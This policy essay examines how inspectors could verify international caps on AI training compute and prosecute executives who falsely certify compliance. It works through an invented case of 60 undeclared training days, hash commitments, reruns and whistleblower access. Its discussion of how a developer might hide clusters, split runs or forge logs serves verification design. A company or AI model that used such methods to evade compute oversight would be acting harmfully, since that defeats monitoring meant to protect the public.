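The bill's prospects are poor for now. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

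### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump secured a voluntary pledge from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies signed the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after their leaders met him at the White House. He published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".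 In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI open.

Like the Paris Declaration, the pledge concerns future conduct. The progress reports to the board could matter more than the signatures because they would contain claims about what the company had already done, and board minutes could later show which directors had read them. But the White House did not announce that any government agency would receive the reports.

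A false public claim to have honoured the pledge could still break laws against deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission normally enforces those laws federally, but Duball notes that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### What a foreign inspector could use

International inspectors would find some useful material in these documents. A transparency report would be a dated record of what a company claimed about a model's risks and tests. The FRONTIER Act requires the report to be machine-readable so that others can check the claims more easily. Large developers would have to keep the full audit report for as long as they deployed one of their models, plus five years. That is longer than nuclear operators must keep their accounts under INFCIRC/153.

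The bill requires the transparency report to include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments. The report need not give the model's training compute, the dates of the training run or the data centres involved, which are the details an inspector of training would want most. Inspectors could infer only that a model with such a report had probably been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

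That threshold is a hundred times the limit in the invented agreement, so a company could break the agreement without owing a report under SB 53 or the federal bill.

The documentation required by the EU's AI Act comes closer to a usable baseline. Providers of general-purpose models must record the computing resources used in training, for example as a number of operations, along with the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Inspectors could compare all three with chip logs and electricity bills. Providers must give the record to the Commission on request. However, the duty generally applies only to models they put on the European market, and developers of some free, open-source models are exempt.

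American companies could remove trade secrets and security details from what they published under the bill. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could ask for the full assessment reports, but the bill gives no such right to an international body, so a treaty would have to provide for sharing them with foreign inspectors.

Another gap is that none of these laws requires a company to list every training run or every site where it trains models. If an inspector found an unreported run at an unlisted data centre, the run might breach the treaty, but it would not contradict anything the company had been asked to declare.

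## An AI training declaration tested against chip records and staff reports

An agreement that limited training compute would need a list of every large training run, with its dates, chips and sites, which current AI laws don't require. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how inspectors could test such a list. They drew on 18 interviews with specialists and assumed that a government might help its companies cheat. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months.

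### Four checks

AI companies and cloud providers would declare the large chip clusters they own and what they used them for. Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA scheme into four checks. The first two in this table concern what the company declared, and the last two what it may have left out.

| Question | What might be wrong | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared computing happen as described? | The company lists one set of code and data but used another | Re-running part of the work, records signed by the chips, traffic between chips |
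| Does the declared work meet the rules? | The company openly lists a model that lacks a required safety test | Tests on the declared model, data and code |
| Did the declared clusters also do something large that is not on the list? | An extra training run between two declared ones | Electricity use and chip-hours that the declared work cannot explain |
| Are there large clusters that nobody declared? | A hidden data centre | Tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspections, intelligence, staff who speak up |

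An executive who certifies an honest account of a forbidden training run has not made a false statement, though the run may put her country in breach of the agreement.

A company that wants to cheat will do so in the way least likely to be caught. If three of the checks would detect a violation nine times in ten and the search for hidden clusters only three times in ten, the company will use a hidden cluster, and the whole system will catch it only about three times in ten. A company could also split a violation, doing half the forbidden work on a declared cluster and half on a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check well below the overall limit, perhaps at half.

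Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most direct view of what the chips did. But the company controls the chips, and such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Separate devices, such as power meters and taps on the cables between chips, avoid some of this risk. They are less precise because inspectors have to infer a chip's work from outside measurements. A tap that recorded 100 gigabytes a second would also fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. As with ships' oil meters, whoever controls the equipment can make it give false readings.

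*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could begin without new technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Counting gets harder if a company spreads one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. One remedy is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside, while letting chips within a group exchange it quickly. A group of 128 chips could then answer users' text queries but could not usefully join a larger training run. Most of the methods in the paper would need years of research before anyone could use them.

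The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty also starts with the chips. The treaty would require countries to keep their larger clusters in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

### An invented case: 60 extra days

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ FLOP. The chief executive of an invented company certifies that its only run last year used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and, according to the declaration, averaged 40 per cent of that speed, a figure known as its utilisation. The certificate gives no dates, so inspectors work out how long the run should have taken:

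20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds = 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day

9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.9 × 10²³ = 130 days

The chips' activity logs show 190 days of work. At the same rate, that comes to 1.31 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 4.1 × 10²⁵ more than the executive certified. The inspectors put the combined standard error at 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the gap is slightly more than three standard errors. If the certified figure was right and the error estimate was sound, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 700 cases.

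The evidence that the company broke the limit is weaker. The inspectors' total is only 3.1 × 10²⁵ above the limit of 10²⁶, or about 2.4 standard errors. The true figure could be 9.8 × 10²⁵, in which case the company kept to the agreement but its executive certified the wrong number.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the utilisation figure, and longer logs would not reduce it. If the chips had averaged 27 per cent utilisation, 190 days of work would come to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the certified total. At 30 per cent, the total would be just inside the limit. The inspectors should therefore find out where the 40 per cent figure came from before they accuse anyone.

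### Testing the innocent explanations

The company has to account for 60 days of work by 20,000 chips to defend its declaration, but only 45 of those days to show that it stayed under the limit.

It might say that the chips were serving users. That should be easy to check, because millions of queries leave billing records and steady external data traffic. Chips that answer queries also tend to spend more time waiting for data from memory, so the 40 per cent rate would probably be too high for those days. Power readings can help distinguish training from serving, though Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to be conclusive on their own.

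Failures are another possible explanation. When equipment breaks during a long run, engineers restart from the last saved snapshot of the model and repeat the training done since then. If this happened 200 times and the company lost two hours each time, it would explain nearly 17 days. The company might also have abandoned an entire first attempt because the model stopped improving. Error logs, repair tickets and messages between engineers should show when the failures happened, and forging all of these afterwards would take a lot of work.

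A subtler explanation is that the company and the inspectors counted different things. Developers often estimate training compute from the model, without looking at the chips. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 10¹² parameters that trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens would have needed:

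6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the certificate exactly. But many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, which can raise the six operations to about eight. The chips would then have performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within one standard error of the inspectors' estimate. In that case, the company complied if the agreement uses the rule of thumb, but broke the limit if the agreement counts every operation the chips perform.

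Finally, the utilisation figure may be wrong. Inspectors could run the company's code on a sample of its chips and measure the speed. They would also need to know the number format, because many chips do arithmetic about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. On those chips, 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit means about twice as many operations a second as 40 per cent in 16-bit.

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps if doubts remain. Inspectors could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, require the company to pause the cluster, or seek partial penalties.

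### What exactly did the executive sign?

Suppose the inspectors obtain the records of the software that assigned jobs to the chips. These show that the final run took 130 days, an abandoned first attempt took 35, and the chips served users for the other 25. Everyone now agrees on what happened, but the verdict still depends on what the agreement counts:

| What counts towards the limit | Total at the declared rate | Was the certified figure true? | Did the company keep to the limit? |
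|---|---|---|---|
| The final run only | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| The final run and the abandoned attempt | 1.14 × 10²⁶ | No | No |
| Everything the chips did | 1.31 × 10²⁶ | No | No |

If the executive had signed only the words "we complied", she could say she meant the first definition. Prosecutors would have to show that the rules excluded that reading and that she knew it. California's abandoned perjury clause would have raised a similar problem.

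A better certificate would list facts and leave the conclusion to the inspectors. It could contain:

- every training run above a low threshold, including abandoned ones, with start and end dates
- the number, type and location of the chips used for each run
- the operations in each run, with the counting method and number format
- any later training of the same model
- codes that identify the logs and model snapshots behind these figures
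- a statement that the chips did no other large-scale work, apart from listed exceptions

Certified dates make the declaration much easier to test. Suppose the executive had certified that the only run began on 2 March and ended on 9 July, which is 130 days. If the logs show the same job still running in August, the certificate is wrong regardless of utilisation or standard errors. The company also could not easily explain the extra days by claiming that its chips ran slowly, because a certificate that gives the operations, chips and dates also determines the average speed.

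Later training belongs on the list because it can make a model much more capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A certificate that covered only the first stage would have left out whatever computing produced those gains.

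### Why outside estimates make a weak baseline

Researchers regularly publish estimates of how much computing went into well-known models, but recent experience with Claude suggests that these may be a poor substitute for the company's own figures in an inspection. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Companies usually keep these figures secret to protect themselves from competitors.

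Kaplan's statement is also limited as evidence because it gives a ceiling for most of the models rather than a figure for each, and because he did not make it under threat of criminal penalty.

The disclosure still led at least one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, to revise his numbers. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models were initially trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit format, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, he halved the chip figure to about 25,000. He now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and a smaller model than he had assumed. He had based his earlier guess partly on prices and profit margins, which reveal little about how a company trained a model.

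The invented company exceeded its declared total by 46 per cent. An outside estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two could not detect that excess, and it would be an even worse basis for accusing a person of lying. Such estimates can still help inspectors decide where to look first.

The disclosure also bears on the search for hidden clusters. backslashN thought it very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because a secret project needs fewer chips if good models need fewer operations. At the speed of the invented company's chips, 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 7,900 chips, but 10²⁵ would take only about 800, a smaller cluster than those Baker and colleagues designed their checks for. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much computing the most worrying capabilities require. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will work for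 ever, since chips and training methods keep improving, and think verification can at best give governments time to prepare defences.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for national laws. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks this threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

A better baseline would come from people with access to the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk staff. They would monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power between uses. If their access included the job records, they could compare a compute total with the jobs it covers before an executive signed.

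### Fixing the record in advance

A dishonest company could rewrite its logs after learning that inspectors were coming, but a cryptographic commitment makes that detectable. The company runs a file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different code, and with a sound hash function there is no practical way to make a second file with the same code.

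The company sends the inspectorate the code and keeps the file. The code reveals almost nothing about the file's contents as long as nobody can guess them, and adding a random number to the file prevents guessing. If inspectors later ask for the file, they recalculate its code and compare it with the one they received.

In the invented case, the company could send two codes every evening, one for the day's chip logs and one for a snapshot of the model. If inspectors asked in October for the log of 20 July, the company could not substitute a new version in which the chips were idle. But it could have written a false log on 20 July and sent the code for that. A commitment proves that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the file was accurate.

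Commitments bind the company before it knows what inspectors will examine, as mailbox declarations do at nuclear fuel plants. To get away with a false log, the company would have to start falsifying it during the training run and keep it consistent with electricity bills, repair records and staff messages for months.

The company could still claim to have lost an awkward file, so the rules should penalise it for failing to produce any file whose code it has lodged. It could also never lodge a code for the extra work. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a secure count of the work records they have signed, so that a missing record would leave a gap in the sequence. This depends on security features that today's chips may not have.

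Commitments would also show exactly which records the executive's signature covers. Because one code can cover thousands of others, a single line on the certificate could identify every log and snapshot behind the declaration. If an engineer later gave inspectors a different log for the same day, the inspectors could tell at once which version the executive had certified, but they would still have to find out which was accurate.

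### Re-running part of the training

Commitments are more useful when inspectors can test the files. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model in their memory, and that developers keep enough records to show which training run produced each snapshot. His proposal built on work by Jia and colleagues, who suggested in 2021 that a developer could prove it had trained a model by letting someone else repeat parts of the training.

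If the company had saved a snapshot every hour, the check would work like this:

1. Inspectors choose an hour of the run at random.
2. The company supplies the snapshot from the start of that hour, along with the code and data it used next. Inspectors check these against the commitments.
3. Inspectors repeat the hour's training on computers that both sides have secured, so the company's secrets cannot leak and nobody can tamper with the result.
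4. They compare the result with the company's snapshot from the end of the hour.

If the company had faked a tenth of its record, a random sample of 20 hours would have about an 88 per cent chance of including a fake one. Repeating 20 hours of work by 20,000 chips would take 2,000 similar chips a little over eight days. Nobody has yet built a computing centre that rival governments trust for this purpose, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls building one "a tall order".

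Even a genuine record will match a rerun only approximately, because chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a forger could exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues therefore require that running the declared work reproduce the declared results, and that it be impractical to produce a record that passes this test without doing the work. In 2023, Choi and colleagues examined how developers could fake such records and what further tests might detect the fakes. Researchers do not yet know which combination of tests would be enough.

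Limiting the company's spare computing power would help, since producing a convincing fake may take a lot of computing. If inspectors can account for most of what the company's chips did, the company has less computing power left for forgery.

Re-running the declared training would not have exposed the hypothetical company, because the 130 days on its list were genuine and every hour that inspectors repeated would have matched. The list left out another 60 days, which only the activity logs revealed. Inspectors could, however, compare the snapshot of 9 July with the model that the company later sold. The two would differ if the company had secretly trained the model for longer. The company might answer that it had made only small improvements after the main run, but the certificate should have listed those as well.

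### Letting employees see the declaration

Chip logs can show that the chips were busy but may not show why, which the engineers who used the chips would know. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their main sources of evidence, and consider both fairly simple to start because they need no new hardware.

Employees cannot recognise a false declaration if they have never seen it, and companies have good reasons to keep their declarations confidential. An engineer may know that a training run lasted until September without realising that this contradicts the declaration. Only the few people who prepared the document would know both what the company did and what it told the inspectors, and they are the people most likely to be involved in any deception.

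Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially view some of their employer's claims. In the invented case, the inspectorate could invite staff to a private room and show each person the entries about clusters they had worked on. An engineer who read that the only run ended on 9 July could say that she had restarted the same job in August. A technician who had installed chips at a fourth data centre could point out that the list had only three, an omission that logs from the declared sites would not reveal.

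If only employees with complaints met the inspectors, the company could easily identify them, so inspectors should see everyone or a random selection. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings, which make it harder for a company or government to silence a witness. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could limit their questions to agreed subjects.

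An employee can be mistaken. For example, the engineer who restarted the job in August might not know that her colleagues were using it to repair a fault in a model already on sale. Her report would be a reason to check the job records for that week. The case would be stronger if a member of the power team and someone from customer support independently gave the same dates, particularly if neither knew what the logs showed.

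Confidential reports to inspectors would do little to prove what the executive knew, because she would never have seen them. If the company showed staff a draft of the declaration and gave her their written objections before she signed, those objections could help show what she knew, like the exceptions that managers list in sub-certifications of company accounts. An honest executive could also use them to correct the mistake before signing.

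Staff reports work best when many people know about the project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers about three models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 per cent. For a group of ten, it would be about 18 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence each other and a company that meant to cheat would choose loyal people.

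As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know about a secret training run. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still have to build and maintain the data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it would become potential witnesses.

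## From an inspector's finding to a criminal charge

Suppose the chief executive in the invented case certified that her company's only training run ended on 9 July, but the chip logs show the same job still running in August. The company has blamed equipment failures and customer queries, but neither explanation fits the job records. The inspectorate can tell member states that the declaration was false. To convict the executive, a national prosecutor must obtain the evidence, persuade a court to admit it, and prove that she knew when she signed that the job had run into August.

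### Getting the file to a prosecutor

Governments wrote the existing secrecy rules to protect their own secrets and those of their companies. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the chemical weapons inspectorate may release confidential information about a country if that country expressly consents, or through procedures the member states have approved. Staff must not pass on what they learn, even after they leave.

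The annex also bars inspectors from recording information that they come across by chance and that has no bearing on compliance. An inspector who overheard that the chief executive had personally approved the August run might have to leave that out of the record, because the country would be in breach no matter who had approved it.

Declarations circulate more freely, since the OPCW routinely gives them to all members. A foreign government could therefore have the false statement but not the evidence that contradicts it.

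The article on research restrictions of the draft AI treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* similarly has no procedure for passing evidence to prosecutors. It would have each country punish banned research under its own law. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, but their reports would go to an Executive Council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential.

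The simplest remedy is for governments to consent in advance. On joining an AI agreement, each government could authorise the inspectorate to send the country's prosecutors a defined file whenever a company's explanations fail to resolve a discrepancy. The file would contain the certificate, the records that contradict it, the company's explanations and a list of everyone who had handled the evidence.

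Prosecutors would need permission to show the whole file to the defence. The International Criminal Court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, nearly collapsed over this in 2008. The prosecutor had accepted documents about Lubanga under a rule that allows him to promise secrecy for material used solely to generate new evidence, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The ICC Stays Lubanga’s Prosecution* (2008). The United Nations refused to lift the confidentiality of 156 documents, according to *ICC Unable to Open Its First Trial* (2008). In their *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), the judges halted the case indefinitely because some of the material might have helped Lubanga. They let it resume that November, after the UN and other providers relented, and convicted him in 2012.

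An AI inspectorate's file would also contain material that helped the defence, such as the calculation that the company stayed within the limit if its chips averaged 30 per cent of full speed. Secret intelligence would be harder to disclose. Good Authority's *Holding Syria accountable for chemical attacks will be tough without sharing intelligence* describes how governments can give tips to an international body, which keeps the tips secure, gathers more evidence and shares its conclusions. Those conclusions may satisfy other governments, but a defendant cannot challenge them without seeing the evidence behind them.

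### Can inspectors testify?

The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) makes the agency's officials immune from legal process for anything they say, write or do in their official capacity. It also makes the agency's documents inviolable wherever they are. A court in a country that accepts the agreement therefore cannot force an inspector to testify about an inspection or make the agency produce its files.

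The immunity exists for the agency's benefit, so the agency can waive it. It has "the right and the duty to waive" an official's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The agency decides whether those conditions are met, so a prosecutor can only request a waiver. The agency must also cooperate with national authorities in the administration of justice. The OPCW's confidentiality annex mentions waiver only for staff who commit serious breaches of secrecy.

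International bodies have waived immunity when their own staff were suspects. In 2005, the UN was dealing with corruption in its oil-for-food programme, which had let Iraq sell oil to buy humanitarian supplies. UN News' *Acting on new Oil-for-Food report, Annan lifts official's immunity, pledges further steps* reports that the Secretary-General lifted one official's immunity after an American prosecutor contacted him, and promised to do the same for the programme's former head if he received a properly supported request.

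If immunity is waived so that an inspector can testify, lawyers could also use cross-examination to learn how inspectors choose sites, and staff at the next company might treat inspectors as police. An AI agreement could include a standing waiver covering only testimony about how inspectors collected, copied and stored a particular item. Inspectors could then authenticate a log without giving an opinion on anyone's guilt.

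### Collecting the evidence again

National police can often avoid the problem by gathering the evidence themselves. Their officers have no international immunity, and prosecutors can call them as witnesses. In the United States, a judge may issue a search warrant based on reliable second-hand information, so an inspectorate's report could justify a search even if the jury never saw it.

The case of Frans van Anraat shows how inspectors' concerns and national evidence can point to the same person. The Dutch businessman bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient, and supplied it to Iraq in the 1980s, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). UN weapons inspectors considered him an important middleman. JURIST's *Genocide trial begins for Dutchman accused of supplying chemicals to Iraq* (2005) reports that American customs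 officers had linked him to four shipments in their own criminal investigation. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and the appeal court sentenced him to 17 years.

Iraq's declaration to the UN may also have contributed to the conviction. In *Interpellatievragen van het lid Van Bommel*, a set of parliamentary questions from 2008, Van Bommel treated it as fact that the declaration was used in part at the trial. If he was right, a government's declaration helped to convict a private trader who had not signed it.

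The OPCW and British prosecutors divided the work in a similar way after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020) recounts that the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the type of agent. Prosecutors relied on British evidence to justify charges against two Russians.

Police can only collect evidence that still exists, and by October the hypothetical company might have deleted its August logs or sold the chips. The agreement should therefore require a company to preserve all related records once inspectors notify it of a discrepancy. If the company has already submitted codes computed from its logs, police will also know exactly which files to demand.

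Some evidence, such as a power reading or a sample from equipment since cleaned, cannot be collected twice. For such evidence, prosecutors need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the item and what they did with it. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) describes how inspectors in Iraq improved their procedures after a dispute over missile warheads. In 1998 one laboratory found traces indicating the nerve agent VX on warhead fragments, and Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested other fragments. All three found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, which was not necessarily VX.

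UNMOVIC later required at least two outside laboratories to analyse each sample independently. It gave one portion to Iraq and kept another for reference. Inspectors could do the same with chip logs at very little cost by leaving one copy with the company, analysing a second and sealing a third.

### Machine records and live witnesses

American courts have made it fairly easy to authenticate digital evidence. Since December 2017, federal rules have allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original because both have the same hash code. The other side must have a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Even if the codes match, the defence can argue that the company's logging equipment was faulty.

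The Constitution also gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally cannot use an absent witness's formal statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), it applied this rule to laboratory certificates. Several federal appeals courts have held that raw machine output is not a witness's statement, although a person's interpretation of it can be.

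These rules would affect each part of the case against the executive differently:

| Evidence | Main objection | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate's report | It is hearsay, and the exception for public records excludes investigative findings offered against a criminal defendant | Use it to obtain a warrant, then prove the facts separately |
| Chip logs | Someone changed them, or the equipment recorded them wrongly | Codes lodged at the time, and a technician who can explain the equipment |
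| The estimate of 1.31 × 10²⁶ operations | It depends on an analyst's assumption about how fast the chips ran | The analyst testifies, and the defence receives the data to repeat the calculation |
| An engineer's confidential account | The defence cannot question her | Treat it as a lead unless she agrees to testify |

The engineer was more willing to tell inspectors that she had restarted the job because her account would be confidential. A jury can hear it only if she gives up that protection, so her choice may decide the case. Prosecutors should therefore use what she said to find messages and job records that do not depend on her testimony.

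### What an executive can be forced to disclose

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give testimony that incriminates them. A compulsory declaration could conflict with this right, because an executive who had ordered a forbidden run would have to confess to it or lie.

The Supreme Court created an exception to the privilege against self-incrimination for records that the law requires businesses to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit and vegetable wholesaler had to hand over sales records kept under wartime price controls, and prosecutors could use them against him. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the court held that a man could not be punished for failing to register and pay an occupational tax on betting, because registering and paying would have exposed him to prosecution for illegal gambling. The court reached the same result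 in *Grosso v. United States* (1968) for a tax on the bets themselves. There it also set out three conditions for the required-records exception: the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the business must customarily keep records of that kind, and the records must have "public aspects".

An AI declaration should resemble Shapiro's invoices more than Marchetti's registration, because most developers run lawful businesses and already keep job records. A form covering every run above a low threshold would mostly collect information about legal activity, whereas one covering only runs above the limit would come close to requiring a confession.

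Companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but an executive might refuse to sign because a truthful certificate would incriminate her. She could not sign a false one and rely on the privilege afterwards. The Supreme Court held in *Bryson v. United States* (1969) that lying is not a lawful way to challenge the government's right to ask a question. If she refused, another officer could sign instead. Her refusal would also give inspectors a reason to look more closely, even if prosecutors could not use it against her.

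Under European human rights law, the privilege against self-incrimination mainly protects a suspect's answers rather than documents. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when government inspectors investigated its takeover of another drinks company. The law required him to answer their questions, and prosecutors later used the transcripts at his trial. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this use of the transcripts had made the trial unfair. It rejected the argument that the complexity of corporate fraud justified an exception. But it also said the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. Chip logs and emails would normally count as such material.

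The court considered false declarations in *Allen v. United Kingdom* (2002), a case about a man who had understated his assets to the tax authorities. It found that he had not been forced to reveal an earlier crime, because the false declaration was itself the crime. By then Britain had responded to the Saunders ruling by restricting how criminal trials could use answers that people were compelled to give company inspectors, with an exception for prosecutions over false answers.

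An AI agreement could make the same distinction. Prosecutors could use a routine annual certificate if it was false. If inspectors required the executive to answer questions once they suspected her, prosecutors could charge her with lying in her answers but could not use truthful answers to prove an earlier offence.

### How much proof is enough

OPCW investigators look for "reasonable grounds". In Syria, they named perpetrators when the information would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that those named were involved, according to an article in Clingendael Spectator. The article argues that such information gives prosecutors useful context but is not evidence that would meet the criminal standard.

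Suppose inspectors check 1,000 certificates, ten of which contain a serious error, and investigate any discrepancy of at least three standard errors. That test would flag about three of the 990 accurate certificates by chance. If it also caught nine of the ten inaccurate ones, inspectors would have about 12 cases, and nine of them (75 per cent) would involve a real error. If three of those nine errors were honest mistakes, only half of the 12 signers would have lied. Such a test is a good way to decide whom to question, but a court could not convict on its result alone.

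If the certificate included the words "to the best of my knowledge", as the American chemical form does, the August logs alone would not show that it was false. Without those words, the logs alone could support a civil fine or a correction order, but prosecutors would still need evidence of what the executive knew. Where an executive cannot vouch for a figure, the form could require her to name the person who supplied it and list the checks she made. Meeting records and computer logs could show whether she had made them.

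Van Anraat's case shows how courts can infer knowledge from circumstances, and the limits of that inference. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the appeal court found that he knew his chemical was being used to make mustard gas. He also knew that Iraq was fighting a long war and had already used the gas, so he must have been very aware that it would use more. But the evidence did not establish even the lower level of intent that Dutch law might have required for complicity in genocide, so the court acquitted him of that charge.

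Dutch prosecutors had charged him with war crimes as an alternative to genocide, so his acquittal on the genocide charge did not free him. A prosecutor in an AI case could likewise charge the executive with false certification and, if the evidence supported it, with obstructing inspectors or destroying records. If jurors doubted the witnesses who said she knew the certification was false, as jurors did in the Scrushy trial, they might still convict her of ordering staff to delete the August logs.

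### The case for personal liability

A company may treat a fine as a business cost, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the time herself. Even a small chance of prison may matter to someone with a high income and a public reputation, particularly if the company gains far more from the lie than she does.

The effect on subordinates may be more important. An engineer who objects to a false figure can normally say only that it is wrong. If she has to sign for it, she can say that signing would be a crime, and her manager would have to find someone else or drop the demand. Suppose a false declaration needs five people to sign for different parts, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. A company would try to choose more compliant signers, but each replacement would create another potential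 witness.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The certification penalties may have helped prompt one HealthSouth finance chief to expose the fraud. The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the test-cheating software had no personal certification to support them, and nobody can say whether one would have changed the result.

### When the government is part of the lie

A government that wanted the forbidden training run would have little reason to prosecute the executive who concealed it. That obstacle can last for years, as in Syria. The Syrian Network for Human Rights' *From Documentation to Accountability* (2026) attributes 217 chemical attacks to Assad's government. OPCW fact-finders confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 43 of the 58 incidents they investigated. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council referral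 to the court. The network's director, Fadel Abdulghany, said in May 2026 that the evidence existed but no judicial institution could use it.

Prosecution became possible only after the Assad government fell. AFP's *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons* (2026) reports the July arrest of a man the authorities accuse of running sarin depots. Ibrahim's *Justice minister, OPCW chief discuss accountability for chemical weapons use* (2026) describes a discussion in October between Syria's justice minister and the head of the OPCW. But in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) warned prosecutors not to charge any detainee unless they could identify a specific incident and supporting evidence. The Syrian Network for Human Rights considers the largest gap in the evidence to be how political leaders authorised the attacks that officers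 carried out. A prosecutor in an AI case could likewise have perfect chip logs but lack evidence connecting the engineers who ran a job to the executive who approved it.

*Exceptional Chemical Weapons Tribunal Website FAQs*, from the Syrian human rights group SCM, proposes an international tribunal for chemical weapons because existing bodies can gather evidence but not judge it. Governments are unlikely to create a similar tribunal for misreported computing, and they have more realistic ways to pressure a country that will not act.

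One option is a joint investigation, which would suit a case involving an AI company with engineers in one country and chips in another. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, investigators from five countries pooled their evidence, and a Dutch court convicted three men in 2022. However, none of them attended the trial, and the court could not make them serve their sentences.

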